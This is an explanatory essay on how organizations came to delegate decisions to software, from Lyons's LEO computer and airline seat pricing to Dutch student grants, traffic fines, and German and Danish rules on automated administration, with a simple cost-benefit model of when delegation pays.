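# How organizations came to hand decisions to software, and what decides which ones

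## What it means to hand a decision to software

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide individual cases, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, how much tax a household owes, or what fine a speeding driver has to pay. Firms and governments have used software this way since the 1950s, at first in payroll and other clerical work and later in lending, pricing and insurance. Some now extend the practice to AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments.

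A delegated decision is one that takes effect without a person deciding the case. People still write the rules, maintain the software and hear appeals, but nobody looks at the individual case before the answer goes out. The boundary of delegation is the line between the decisions software makes and the decisions people make in a given organization at a given time.

### Four degrees of delegation

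When a student applies for a study grant, someone has to collect the facts, check them against the rules, set the amount and issue the decision. Software can do any part of that work. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, uses several of the possible arrangements.

1. Software gathers the facts and an official does the rest. Kela uses AI to pre-process the attachments that applicants send in and to translate their documents, and a person checks every translation before it plays any part in a decision.
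2. Software recommends. The official sees a proposed grant and accepts it, changes it or rejects it.
3. Software decides routine cases and refers the rest to officials. Kela lists student aid among its automated decisions on the condition that the award matches what the student applied for.
4. Software decides all cases of a given kind. Adjustments of benefit rates that follow directly from the law, also on Kela's list, come close to this.

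A decision counts as delegated once software settles the routine cases. *Automated decision-making*, from the Finnish Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus), draws the line at the same point, defining an automated decision as one made without review and approval by a human. The Centre's rules also allow an arrangement that doesn't fit neatly into the four degrees, in which a person first assesses whatever needs case-by-case consideration and software then issues the decision. For example, an official might make the difficult judgment of whether illness excuses a student's slow progress, then leave the software to work out the months and the money and issue the decision.

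Writers on business computing, such as Power, Heavin and Keenan in *Decision Systems Redux* (2019), use a coarser division between decision support, which helps a person choose, and decision automation, which picks among predefined solutions in a specific, repetitive task. Loan approval is one of their examples of automation. A bank moves from support to automation when the software's approval commits the money without a loan officer signing off.

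The software's capability does not determine which arrangement an organization adopts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents on five levels by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer, and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. The same distinction applies to much simpler programs. Software that could calculate every study grant correctly may still have to wait for an official to approve each one.

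### Programmed and nonprogrammed decisions

Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who helped found artificial intelligence, gave an early and still common account of which decisions suit software. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), he called decisions programmed to the extent that they are "repetitive and routine" and a definite procedure exists for handling them, so that nobody has to treat each one as new. Nonprogrammed decisions are "novel, unstructured and consequential", and people have to handle them with their general capacity for intelligent action. Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, quote both definitions and point out that Simon meant them as the ends of a continuum.

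A process can be "programmed" in this sense without a computer. Myers's *The Impact of Computers on Management* describes how a large manufacturer programmed its payroll before it had computers, by specifying the steps and assigning clerks to carry them out in sequence. Gorry and Morton preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured" to avoid suggesting that a computer was involved.

They also used Simon's three phases of a decision to show what makes one fully structured. The phases are noticing that a decision is needed, working out the options, and choosing one. In a simple stockroom, all three can follow rules. Stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to reorder, and the order goes out. An ordinary grant application works the same way. Its arrival triggers the process, the law lists the possible awards, and a calculation determines which one applies. If the law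 instead requires the agency to help students in "exceptional hardship", the first phase stays routine, but the other two may not. Open-ended decisions, whose options and criteria nobody has listed in advance, are at the far end of the continuum.

A decision's place on the continuum can change. Power and colleagues quote the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who wrote in 1966 that the computer would replace managers only in functions they could clearly explain, and that the number of such functions was continuously growing. On that view, calling a decision "nonprogrammed" partly means that people have not yet managed to spell out how to make it.

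Simon treated a decision as an individual's choice among alternatives, made by comparing their consequences. *Making Choices Rational* sets this view against two rival accounts. James March, who also studied organizations, argued that people in them often ask which rule fits the situation and their own role, without weighing consequences at all. That is a fair description of most benefit decisions, and it helps to explain why they were easy to program. Robert Burgelman's study of the chipmaker Intel found that the company's strategy had changed well before its managers formally decided to change it. An agency can likewise hand over a decision without meaning to. It may automate the forms, then the calculation, then the letter, and find that officials no longer decide anything.

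### Discretion and who holds it

Discretion is the freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open. For example, an official has discretion if they may excuse a late application, but not if they must reject every late one. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) used Dutch student grants and traffic fines to sort large public agencies into three types according to where this discretion lies.

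In a street-level agency, an official makes the decision. The computer, if there is one, stores data and prints letters. An official handling a student's application may telephone the student, estimate the income of parents who keep poor accounts, and make allowances.

In a screen-level agency, an official still handles the file but works within a computer system's forms. Fixed templates determine which facts about the student matter, and built-in decision trees leave the official little to decide.

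In a system-level agency, the software decides, and no official handles an individual case unless the student objects. The remaining staff design and run the system, manage the flow of work, or answer questions and complaints.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion in a system-level agency passes to the designers rather than disappearing. They have to decide what counts as "income", or when a student is "living with parents", before the program can run, and that choice then governs every application. A court can review whether an official applied the rules properly to one student, but a designer's choice is closer to writing the rules, so Bovens and Zouridis treated it mainly as a problem of political control and accountability.

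Their claim covered large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. Later work qualified the claim even for large agencies. In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens note that where the law is complex, officials can keep some control by choosing how they enter the facts. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar's 2007 conclusion that computers had concealed discretion at the working level rather than moving it elsewhere. An official who knows which result each entry will produce still has a decision to make, though that decision may not be recorded.

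### Formal and real authority

Another difficulty is that when software recommends a decision and an official approves it, the official may not determine the outcome. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided.

In their model a subordinate proposes a project to a superior, who has the right to overrule. The superior can study the options, at a cost, and succeeds in learning what each is worth with probability $E$. The subordinate learns it with probability $e$. The superior's expected payoff is

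$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

Here $B$ is the value to the superior of the best project, $g_P(E)$ is the cost of studying the options, and $\alpha$, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of $B$ that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favorite project. The first term covers cases where the superior is informed and picks the best project. The second covers cases where only the subordinate is informed. The superior then does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, since it is worth something on average, while a blind pick might turn out very badly. In these cases the subordinate has real authority, although the superior still holds the right to decide.

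In the grant example, the official is the superior and the software is the subordinate. If the software produces a proposal for every application ($e = 1$) and the official has time to study one file in twenty ($E = 0.05$), the official signs every decision, but the software's proposal settles 95 percent of them. The harm this does depends on $\alpha$, which here measures how closely the programmed rules match what the official would have chosen after reading the file.

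The analogy is limited because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate is a person with private interests, who puts more effort into finding good projects when the superior is less likely to interfere, while software has no effort to withhold. Their account of why superiors lose control applies better. They name overload and urgency among the causes, and a benefits office with a backlog has both, so an official may approve proposals unread without being lazy or credulous. In *Germany*, a survey of German law on automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) instead stress automation bias, the tendency to overestimate algorithms and trust them blindly. Giving officials more time per file would help with overload but might do little about misplaced trust.

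### How to observe the boundary

Since 2017, Germany's general statute on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions under three conditions, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer. The decision must suit automation, a specific legal provision must permit it, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", meaning room for its own judgment in applying a legal term. Finland's rules, in force since 1 May 2023, rest on a similar idea. Varma, a Finnish pension provider that must follow them, explains in its *Adoption decision* that an authority must first assess which kinds of matter software can decide. Software may then settle a matter if nothing in it needs case-specific consideration, or if a person has already provided that consideration. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, says it uses no learning AI in its automated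 decisions.

A second measure is the share of cases that no person handles. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014, and that they decide about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that Dutch citizens submit each year. Officials handle the rest, including cases flagged as possible fraud. At Kela the share was about 20 percent in February 2026, according to *Clear News* in Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive (2026), a collection of Finnish news in plain language. A new information system costing almost 600 million euros should raise it to about 80 percent. Social assistance will not be fully automated, because it is a discretionary benefit.

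These percentages depend on what they include. About 3.5 million people in the Netherlands pay wage tax without having to file a return, and software enters their official income directly in a national database. Including them in the tax figure raises the automated share from 90 to roughly 92 percent. The child-benefit figure leaves out more because it covers only applications. Once a family is in the system, the software also changes the payment when a child reaches a certain age, and parents receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it.

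The override rate is the share of the software's proposals that people replace with another outcome. Unlike the other two measures, it provides some evidence about real authority, but it is hard to interpret. A rate near zero could mean that the software is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. To find out which, someone has to independently re-examine a sample of approved files.

The three measures can give different results. German law has allowed full automation for years, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find that authorities have barely used it. Software can also decide more in practice than it does formally. Bovens and Zouridis report that by the early 1980s, Dutch grant officers were still formally responsible for each application but "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision, so a count of cases with no human involved would have been zero.

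The European Court of Justice faced this problem in a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but the banks that bought Schufa's scores formally made their own lending decisions. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision when it significantly determines a bank's refusal of credit. It thus considered what actually determined the decision, not just who formally made it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer relay the objection that one can establish whether a person took part, but it may be difficult to prove how heavily that person relied on a score, and an applicant who cannot prove it loses protection.

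Three further properties of a decision affect whether an organization will delegate it. Auditability is whether someone else can establish afterwards what was decided, on what inputs and why, as when an appeals officer reconstructs how the software determined the student's grant. Liability is the legal duty to bear the cost of a wrong decision, which may fall on the agency, the software's supplier or the student. Reversibility is how much of the harm from a wrong decision can be undone once someone finds the error. Back payment can restore a grant refused by mistake, but not the term a student missed for lack of money.

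## Volume and speed: which decisions went first

Businesses first gave computers the decisions that clerks made thousands of times a week by following a written procedure. Calculating wages is a typical example. The procedure may have dozens of steps, but it leaves the clerk almost nothing to choose, and every employee needs the result by payday.

### The LEO computer at Lyons

J. Lyons & Co., a British caterer, ran teashops and bakeries and made very little on each sale. *The Legacy of LEO* (Mason, 2004) cites a calculation that the teashops sold 150 million meals a year at a profit of one farthing (a quarter of an old penny) per meal. That comes to about £156,000 a year, so the cost of the clerks who kept track of the sales mattered a great deal.

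In 1947 two Lyons managers toured the United States to look at office equipment and came back with a proposal for a computer. *The first business computer* (Land, 2000) reproduces the memorandum that went to the board with their report. According to the memorandum, the machine would be able to handle any variation in clerical procedure, provided that someone had settled in advance the conditions governing the variation. Such a procedure is close to what Simon later called a programmed decision. The expected savings were £50,000 a year or more, and the capital cost was about £100,000. Early estimates allowed two years to build the machine and two more to recover the money, which Land, who worked on the project, calls somewhat optimistic. Work on the computer, named LEO for Lyons Electronic Office, began in 1949, and Lyons did not declare it complete until December 1953.

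LEO's first regular job, in 1951, was to calculate each week the value of what each bakery had produced, what had gone to each sales channel and what remained in stock. (Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024) dates the first run to 5 September, and Mason dates it to 29 November.) Clerks had spent 50 hours a week on these calculations. With LEO, preparing the data took 8 hours and running the program took 4½, which Lyons later cut to 30 minutes. The figures went to Geoffrey Salmon, the director in charge of the bakeries, who still made all the decisions about what to do with them.

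Payroll went further, because the program determined how much money went into each worker's envelope. Lyons had more than 30,000 employees, many of them casual, and the program had to handle sick pay, taxes, loan repayments and club subscriptions. It also worked out how many notes and coins each pay office would need. LEO took a second and a half per employee, compared with eight minutes for an experienced clerk. Lyons was paying 10,000 people this way within a year of the pilot run in July 1953. At those rates, a payroll of that size would take a little over four hours of computer time instead of about 1,330 hours of clerks' work. These figures somewhat overstate the computer's advantage, because they leave out the work of writing the program.

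The company then stopped at 10,000 until it had a second computer as a backup, because a breakdown could have delayed every wage packet, whereas a clerk's illness would delay only a few.

The third job, which started in October 1954, moved LEO into the daily running of the business. About 180 teashops ordered from some 250 products, most of which went stale within a day. Each manageress had to send in most of her order two or three days ahead, before she knew whether it would rain. David Caminer, who led the design of LEO's programs, went through old order forms and noticed that a shop ordered much the same things from one Monday to the next. He therefore gave each shop a standard order for each day of the week. According to the Centre for Computing History's *L2 Teashop Orders*, the vans delivered the standard order unless the manageress phoned to amend it.

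Telephone operators called the shops at a set time each day and punched any changes straight onto cards. The data had to reach LEO by 5 p.m., and LEO produced the packing lists by 6 p.m., for deliveries of about 52,000 trays a week. The program added up the orders and compared them with what the kitchens planned to make. If there were too few rolls, it specified a substitute or divided the shortfall among the shops. This last step was fully delegated, because the program followed a rule written earlier by someone at Lyons, without anyone deciding that evening which shops would go short.

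The manageress could still adjust her order in the telephone call, but the program checked for unusually large adjustments to catch managers who were using the phone to cover up poor planning. Mason lists fewer trivial changes to orders among the program's benefits.

The system's savings are hard to establish. Mason gives net savings of about $560 per shop per week. Across 180 shops, that would be more than $5 million a year, or nearly £1.9 million at the exchange rate of the time. This is about twelve times the yearly profit on the meals, so the $560 may be the weekly saving for the whole chain.

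Lyons also had a high-volume job that was hard to justify computerizing. Its wholesale bakery business sent cakes and pies to shopkeepers all over Britain, but the company had cut the paperwork in the 1930s to a single sheet that served as order, packing note, delivery note and invoice, so there was little clerical cost left to save. The invoicing program went ahead in 1956 only after its designers had added related tasks, such as choosing the carton for each order and listing the cash each salesman had to collect.

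### Payrolls, stockrooms and tax offices

In the United States, General Electric's appliance division installed a Univac computer for payroll in 1954. When two Lyons managers visited the country in 1955, they saw Univacs running the payroll at U.S. Steel, but a vice president of IBM told them that computerizing payroll had not paid off at the company's own Poughkeepsie plant and could not be done economically. Still, the historian Thomas Haigh finds that many of the largest American firms computerized their most routine administrative work in the late 1950s.

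Both experiences are plausible because an early computer was expensive no matter how many wages it calculated, so a large employer could recover the expense when a single plant might not. Lyons spread the cost further by doing work for other companies, including part of the payroll for Ford's factory at Dagenham.

Stock control followed a similar pattern. By 1956 one American maker of electrical equipment was putting orders from 13 sales offices on punched cards, which it used to bill customers and restock its warehouses. The product lines involved made up more than 80 percent of its district warehouse activity. For food wholesalers, even punched-card equipment paid only above a certain volume of business, and the savings kept growing as annual sales rose past about $8 million. Most of the gain came from selling goods that would otherwise have been out of stock and from needing less warehouse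 labor, with a smaller part from cheaper office work. A reorder rule that reacts sooner than a busy stock clerk can earn money even if its decisions are otherwise no better than the clerk's.

Governments had even larger numbers of similar cases. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German authorities first automated routine mass procedures in the 1960s, in finance, social affairs and personnel management. Legal scholars were already debating what this meant. Hans Peter Bull's book on "administration by machines" came out in 1964, and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann published a study of law and automation in 1966.

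The administrative procedure act of 1976 let authorities that issued decisions with the aid of automatic equipment skip the usual hearing, and leave out their reasons where the circumstances did not call for them. These exceptions made allowances for volume, since hearing each person and explaining each result takes a lot of work when there are millions of cases. Under the act, officials were still assumed to have some part in the process, and this remained the general rule until the change of 2017.

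Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer contrast tax, where routine measures are frequent, with policing, where a decision may restrict someone's freedom and requires a close look at the individual situation. The police also handle large numbers of cases, so volume alone does not explain why tax decisions went to software first.

### When speed brought in commercial judgment

Software took over pricing and purchasing later and less evenly than payroll. Payroll clerks had little discretion, but experienced people disagree about pricing and purchasing, and companies pay for good judgment in both. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age*, many early business uses of artificial intelligence did little for performance, partly because it was hard to extract knowledge from experienced decision makers and keep it up to date. In the 1970s companies turned to decision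 support instead, but those tools did not catch on widely either. They generally needed skilled users, and managers had to carry out their decisions in a separate program.

Airline seats had neither problem. The choice comes down to a calculation, and the reservation system that sells the seat can apply the answer immediately. An airline can sell a seat today at a discount or hold it for a business traveler who may book later at full fare. Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published the basic rule in 1972. Suppose that $s$ seats are left, the discount fare is $f_d$, the full fare is $f_h$, and $D$ is the number of full-fare passengers still to come. The airline should accept a discount booking if

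$$f_d \ge f_h \cdot P(D \ge s)$$

Selling one seat at a discount turns away a full-fare passenger only if at least $s$ full-fare passengers appear, so the right-hand side is the revenue the airline can expect to lose. In an invented example, the discount fare is $150 and the full fare is $400. With 20 seats left and a 25 percent chance that 20 or more full-fare passengers will book, the expected loss is $100, so the airline should accept the $150. With 10 seats left and a 60 percent chance that they will all sell at full fare, the expected loss is $240, so the airline should refuse the discount booking.

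A person could set booking limits for one flight. But an airline with 1,000 departures a day that sells tickets 330 days ahead has 330,000 flights on sale at once, and every booking changes the number of seats left. Analysts can concentrate on the limits for unusual flights, such as those serving a large sporting event, while software sets them for the rest.

American Airlines began research on managing its seats in the early 1960s. In 1992 it estimated that its system for overbooking, discount seats and connecting passengers had brought in $1.4 billion over three years, and it expected more than $500 million a year to follow. The estimate depends on what the airline assumed it would have earned without the system. American expected the system to make better decisions than its staff could make by hand, whereas Lyons had automated payroll to calculate the same wages with less clerical work.

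In the 2010s, Amazon moved more of its retail managers' work to software. The managers had forecast demand, ordered stock and set prices for their products. Under an initiative called "Hands off the Wheel", software took over much of the ordering and pricing, and former employees say Amazon came to discourage managers from overruling it. As at Lyons sixty years earlier, orders went through by default, and a manager might need a good reason to change one. But Amazon's software also forecast demand, whereas the Lyons order started from what the teashop usually bought, and the manageress supplied the forecast when the weather changed.

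In both businesses the decisions were small and frequent, and their results soon appeared in the sales figures. A company can therefore compare the software's orders with its managers' orders and see which left more unsold stock. Such a comparison is much harder for a decision to enter a new market.

Some decisions come too fast for people to make. Power and colleagues describe JUDGE, an experimental military system from the 1960s for sending aircraft to support ground troops. Experts judged the value of each target as it appeared and left the computer to decide how many aircraft to send. In tests, it did better than the conventional method. Automated trading goes further, since the software may place an order before a person could read it.

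### A test for when delegation pays

These cases suggest a rough test. Suppose an organization makes $N$ decisions of one kind in a year. Each costs $c_h$ if a person makes it and $c_s$ if software does. People get a fraction $e_h$ of them wrong and software a fraction $e_s$. A wrong decision causes a loss $L$, and the organization can undo a share $r$ of that loss, which leaves $L(1-r)$. Building and maintaining the software costs a fixed amount $F$ per year.

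If people decide, the total yearly cost is

$$N\left[c_h + e_h L(1-r)\right]$$

If software decides, it is

$$F + N\left[c_s + e_s L(1-r)\right]$$

Delegation pays when the second total is lower than the first, which means

$$N\left[(c_h - c_s) - L(1-r)(e_s - e_h)\right] > F$$

The first term in the brackets is the saving on each decision, and the second is the cost of any extra errors. If the software makes fewer errors than people do, the second term becomes a gain, as American Airlines expected.

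In an invented example, an agency makes 1 million decisions a year. A person costs $20 per decision and gets 2 percent wrong. Software costs $5 million a year plus $0.10 per decision, and gets 3 percent wrong. Before the annual cost, the software saves $19.90 per decision, but it makes one more error per hundred decisions.

| Loss per error ($L$) | Share undone ($r$) | Cost of extra errors, per decision | Net saving per decision | Yearly result after fixed cost |
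|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | $5 | $14.90 | gain of $9.9 million |
| $5,000 | 0 | $50 | −$30.10 | loss of $35.1 million |
| $5,000 | 0.8 | $10 | $9.90 | gain of $4.9 million |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows, but the answer changes with how much an error costs and how much of the harm the agency can repair. With these figures, delegation pays as long as the unrepaired loss per error stays below $1,490.

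Volume helps only if the software saves money on the average case. In the first row, the agency needs about 336,000 decisions a year to cover the fixed cost, and every decision beyond that adds to its net savings. In the second row, the software loses money on the average case, so no volume is large enough and each additional case adds to the loss.

The test fits the early history fairly well. Lyons's payroll had a large $N$ and a large saving per case. In the bakery invoicing job, $c_h$ was already low, so there was little to gain until the program took on more tasks. At IBM's Poughkeepsie plant, the obstacle was probably a high $F$ spread over too few employees. Credit scores, which lenders adopted later, reduced the cost of assessing each applicant to very little.

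Speed affects the error rates, though it has no symbol of its own. Even a manageress with good judgment will get more orders wrong if she must order three days ahead than if she can wait until the afternoon before. When the deadline is too short for any person to meet, the alternative to software may be a fixed rule or no decision at all.

### What the test leaves out

The formula treats $L$ as a cost to the organization, but much of it may fall on someone else. If the agency in the second row bears only $500 of each $5,000 loss, and the people it wrongly refuses bear the other $4,500, the agency gains $9.9 million, as in the first row. The 10,000 extra errors cost those people $45 million. An organization can therefore have sound financial reasons to delegate a decision even when doing so does more harm than good overall.

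The test also uses average error rates, which don't show how the errors are distributed. If mistakes are independent, a 3 percent error rate on a million cases a year produces close to 30,000 errors every year, and the agency can budget for them. If the software is normally perfect but has a 3 percent chance each year of a fault that makes every decision wrong, the average is the same, but in a bad year the agency faces a million wrong decisions and, at $500 each, a bill of $500 million. This risk is greater with software, which repeats a fault in every case it touches, than with clerks, who rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. The 10,000-employee limit at Lyons was a precaution against a related risk, the failure of the whole system at once.

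An organization also can't measure an error rate without knowing the right answer. A wage is either correct or incorrect, and employees will usually complain if theirs is too low. For a price or a hiring decision, the organization has to define what counts as an error before it can compare people with software, and a poor definition may favor whichever one the organization already prefers.

### The forecasts of 1958 and 1960

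While companies were automating payroll, some researchers expected computers to change management as well. In their 1958 article "Management in the 1980's", Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that large companies would become more centralized. Planning would move from middle managers to specialists and senior executives. Many of the remaining middle jobs would become more routine, with lower status and pay, while a few would move up into top management. They reasoned that middle managers mostly carried information between the top of a company and its operations, which computers could do.

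In 1960, when asked what the corporation of 1985 would look like, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would by then be technically capable of doing any work that people did in organizations, including management. But he expected people to keep the work in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning the work where they gave up least by not doing something else. He expected clerical functions such as accounting and inventory control to be highly automated.

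Simon was broadly right about clerical work, but the technical capability he expected did not arrive by 1985. *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001*, a short guide to his writings, says he was wrong about the long-term impact of computerization, "but everyone was".

The management writer Peter Drucker, in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, recalled experts predicting that middle management would disappear by 1980. Instead it boomed for twenty years, starting just as people were making the prediction. That counts more against the popular version of the forecast than against Leavitt and Whisler, who expected middle management to be reorganized rather than vanish. Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* treats their article as a success and a model for forecasting today.

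Then the trend reversed. According to *Middle Management Downsizing*, nearly all of the thousand largest American firms claimed to have downsized after the early 1980s, and many people blamed information technology. But over thirty years of research, some studies had concluded that computers reduced the number of middle managers and others that they increased it. One proposed explanation is that the result depends on who controls the computers. Senior executives who control them centrally tend to use them to cut middle management, while middle managers who control their own systems tend to use them to expand it. If so, no forecast based on the technology alone could have been right for every company.

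The teashops show that a company could automate many decisions and keep its managers. LEO took over the packing lists and the sharing out of scarce goods, but six or seven manageresses still reported to each section supervisor, and the supervisors to eight divisional superintendents. In one respect LEO gave these people more to do, because it produced reports ranking units from worst to best for someone to act on. Information that is easy to produce can create new decisions, which the test above leaves out because it assumes $N$ is fixed.

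Low volume helps to explain why managers' own decisions stayed with them for so long. If a company chooses a site for a new factory once every five years, $N$, the number of decisions per year, is 0.2. Even if a program could have made that choice well, it would have cost more than the managers' time it saved.

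## Turning judgment into rules that software can follow

High volume gives an organization a reason to automate a decision, but the decision may depend on judgment that nobody knows how to program. Governments with large numbers of such cases often rewrote the law so that the decision depended only on facts a computer could look up and compare. The software therefore applied a slightly different rule from the one officials had been applying.

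### The steps of codification

The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* advises ministries on how to draft laws that software can apply. Suppose a country pays a benefit to people who live there for most of the year and have little money. An official could decide each application after an interview, but before software can decide it, the ministry has to make several changes to the rules.

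Turning judgment into rules starts with listing the facts that count. A program can use only the facts its designers provided for, whereas an official can consider anything that comes up in the interview. Under the agency's standard, there should be no doubt about which facts are relevant and what legal effect each has.

The ministry then replaces vague terms with thresholds. In the agency's example, "majority of the year", which is open to interpretation, becomes "more than 250 calendar days per year". The new wording is clearer, but it changes who qualifies. Someone who spent 200 days in the country was there for the majority of the year but fails the 250-day test. The law also has to define phrases like "household income" by settling who belongs to the household and what counts as income.

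Next, the ministry looks for registers that already hold the facts. If the tax office records taxable income, the benefit law can use taxable income too, and applicants no longer have to send in payslips. If no register fits a concept in the law, the agency suggests that the ministry consider a similar concept for which data exist. The available data can therefore influence what the law measures. For example, a law might use taxable income because it is already recorded, even though it may be a poor guide to what a family can spend.

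The agency recommends studying past decisions to find criteria that settle most cases, and leaving the "residual group" that doesn't fit to the discretion of staff. Developers of expert systems had done something similar with the reasoning of loan underwriters long before this guidance. The alternative is to abolish the exceptions, which costs less because staff no longer have to look for them.

### Dutch student grants

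Dutch student grants went through most of these changes over about thirty years. According to Bovens and Zouridis, the education ministry at first treated a grant as a favor rather than a right. Officials judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, and had great freedom in setting the amount. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive at the office by car and decided anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

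The rewriting began at the end of the process and worked backward. In the mid-1960s, computers started to store student records and print the officials' decisions. To print standard letters, the agency needed standard categories of decision, which led to a standard method of assessment. The agency then knew exactly which information to collect, so it could standardize the forms too. The growing number of applicants added to the pressure to standardize.

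When Parliament passed a new Student Finance Act in 1986, officials already did little more than accept the computer's proposals. The act set out the assessment in detail. Staff now typed in the students' forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the application only if the student objected. Later the students entered the data themselves, and the agency took incomes from the tax office and personal details from the municipalities. The program had no field for cars, so a student who arrived by car would no longer lose the grant.

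Some discretion passed to the people who designed the program. For example, they had to turn the act's provisions on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis add that ministers and members of parliament approved the individual rule changes and the spending on computers, but never openly debated whether they wanted the overall result.

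Some evidence suggests that codified decisions follow the law more closely. Bovens and Zouridis cite research published in 2000 by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on the system too heavily. This favors having software cover the whole decision, but legal quality measures only whether decisions follow the rules, so a decision that correctly applies a bad rule can still score well.

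### Dutch traffic fines

The law on traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, the Netherlands handled speeding under criminal law, and up to three people could judge a case. The police officer who stopped the car could let the driver off with a warning. If the officer wrote a ticket and the driver did not pay, a prosecutor reviewed the case and could raise the fine, lower it or drop the case. A judge decided any case that remained. Each could ask why the driver had been speeding, whether it had happened before and whether anyone had been in danger.

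Dutch criminal law required someone to assess each traffic offense, so cameras alone could not have automated the fines. In 1990 the Netherlands moved ordinary traffic offenses into administrative law, which had no such requirement. Under the new system, a camera photographs the license plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computer sends out the fine. The fine for driving 15 kilometers an hour over the limit is fixed, whatever the circumstances. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law doesn't allow this.

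Drivers can still appeal to the prosecutor, who is then the first person to consider the case, but few do. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the notice, because it did not expect to deal with the public. The remaining discretion lies mostly with the people who set the amounts, place the cameras and design the system.

Bovens and Zouridis explain both cases with a distinction between two kinds of law, which they trace partly to Luhmann, the sociologist who studied law and automation in the 1960s. Some laws have an if/then form. For example, if a driver exceeds the speed limit by a given amount, the fine is a set sum. Other laws name a goal or a set of interests and leave an official to weigh them. Only if/then laws translate easily into a program, so an agency that wants to automate has a reason to ask for more of them.

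### Two German rules on full automation

In Germany, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, a 2017 provision, sets these conditions, and Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an online edition of the act, gives the text. An authority has discretion if the law says that it "may" close a restaurant that breaks the rules. It has a margin of appreciation if it must judge something like a candidate's suitability for a post, and the courts will largely respect its judgment.

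The test only roughly separates what software can do from what it cannot. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that a law may leave the authority no choice of outcome and still use a term such as "prevailing public interest", which requires a weighing that algorithms can't perform. Some scholars would read section 35a as excluding these cases too, but the provision's history doesn't support that reading. Conversely, an authority with discretion can adopt internal guidelines that fix in advance how it will use that discretion, and automation may then be lawful without new legislation.

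Section 155(4) of the Tax Code lets tax offices issue and correct assessments entirely by machine, "provided there is no reason for the individual case to be processed by officials". Automation therefore depends on whether there is anything unusual about the taxpayer, rather than on the kind of rule the authority is applying, as under section 35a. A return goes to an official if a computerized risk filter flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer requests this in a special field on the form. The tax offices keep the filter's criteria secret. The provision allows more than section 35a does, but it covers only tax assessment.

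Neither rule has led to much full automation. Outside tax, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name only a few examples, chiefly broadcasting-fee notices and motor vehicle registration. In Baden-Württemberg, a large state, software handled 12.6 percent of income-tax cases without an official in 2022 and 15.9 percent in 2024, according to Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). The 2024 share would be about 750,000 of the 4.7 million cases the tax offices completed that year. In the Netherlands the share is about 90 percent of returns, though the two countries may count differently.

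The restrictive wording of section 35a can't explain the low share in tax, where it doesn't apply. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention public distrust of how the state handles personal data, reluctance among civil servants, and sixteen states that each choose their own digital strategy. The content of tax law may be another cause, since permission to automate will not help much if legislators keep adding provisions that someone has to check by hand. In a question reproduced in Senat von Berlin's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein* (2025), a member of the city's parliament recalled that the reform was supposed to offset a growing staff shortage, and asked which later changes to tax law had added manual checks.

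Bavaria has since dropped the ban on automating discretionary decisions. Its digital act of 2022 instead requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to offer people advice and hearings by non-digital means.

### Denmark's digital-ready laws

Denmark asks ministries to consider, while drafting a law, whether it needs to leave room for judgment, whereas the German test applies to rules that already exist. Under a political agreement of January 2018, new Danish legislation has had to be fit for digital administration since 1 July of that year. In the explanatory notes to each bill, the ministry states whether the bill follows seven principles, including simple rules, reuse of data and the possibility of automated processing, and it has to give reasons for any departure. The Danish Agency for Digital Government accepts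 some reasons, and it names decisions about a child's welfare as an area where professional judgment should stay.

A government memo, *Reducing administrative burdens with digital-ready legislation* (2020), describes several laws drafted this way. One concerned environmental zones, the city districts where diesel vehicles must have particulate filters. Parliament wanted to extend the requirement to older diesel cars, which would have meant many more roadside checks by people using their judgment. The law therefore made a vehicle's owner responsible for its presence in a zone, no matter who was driving. A camera can identify the license plate and the vehicle register gives the owner's name, so the authorities can send fines automatically, without the investigation needed to find out who was driving.

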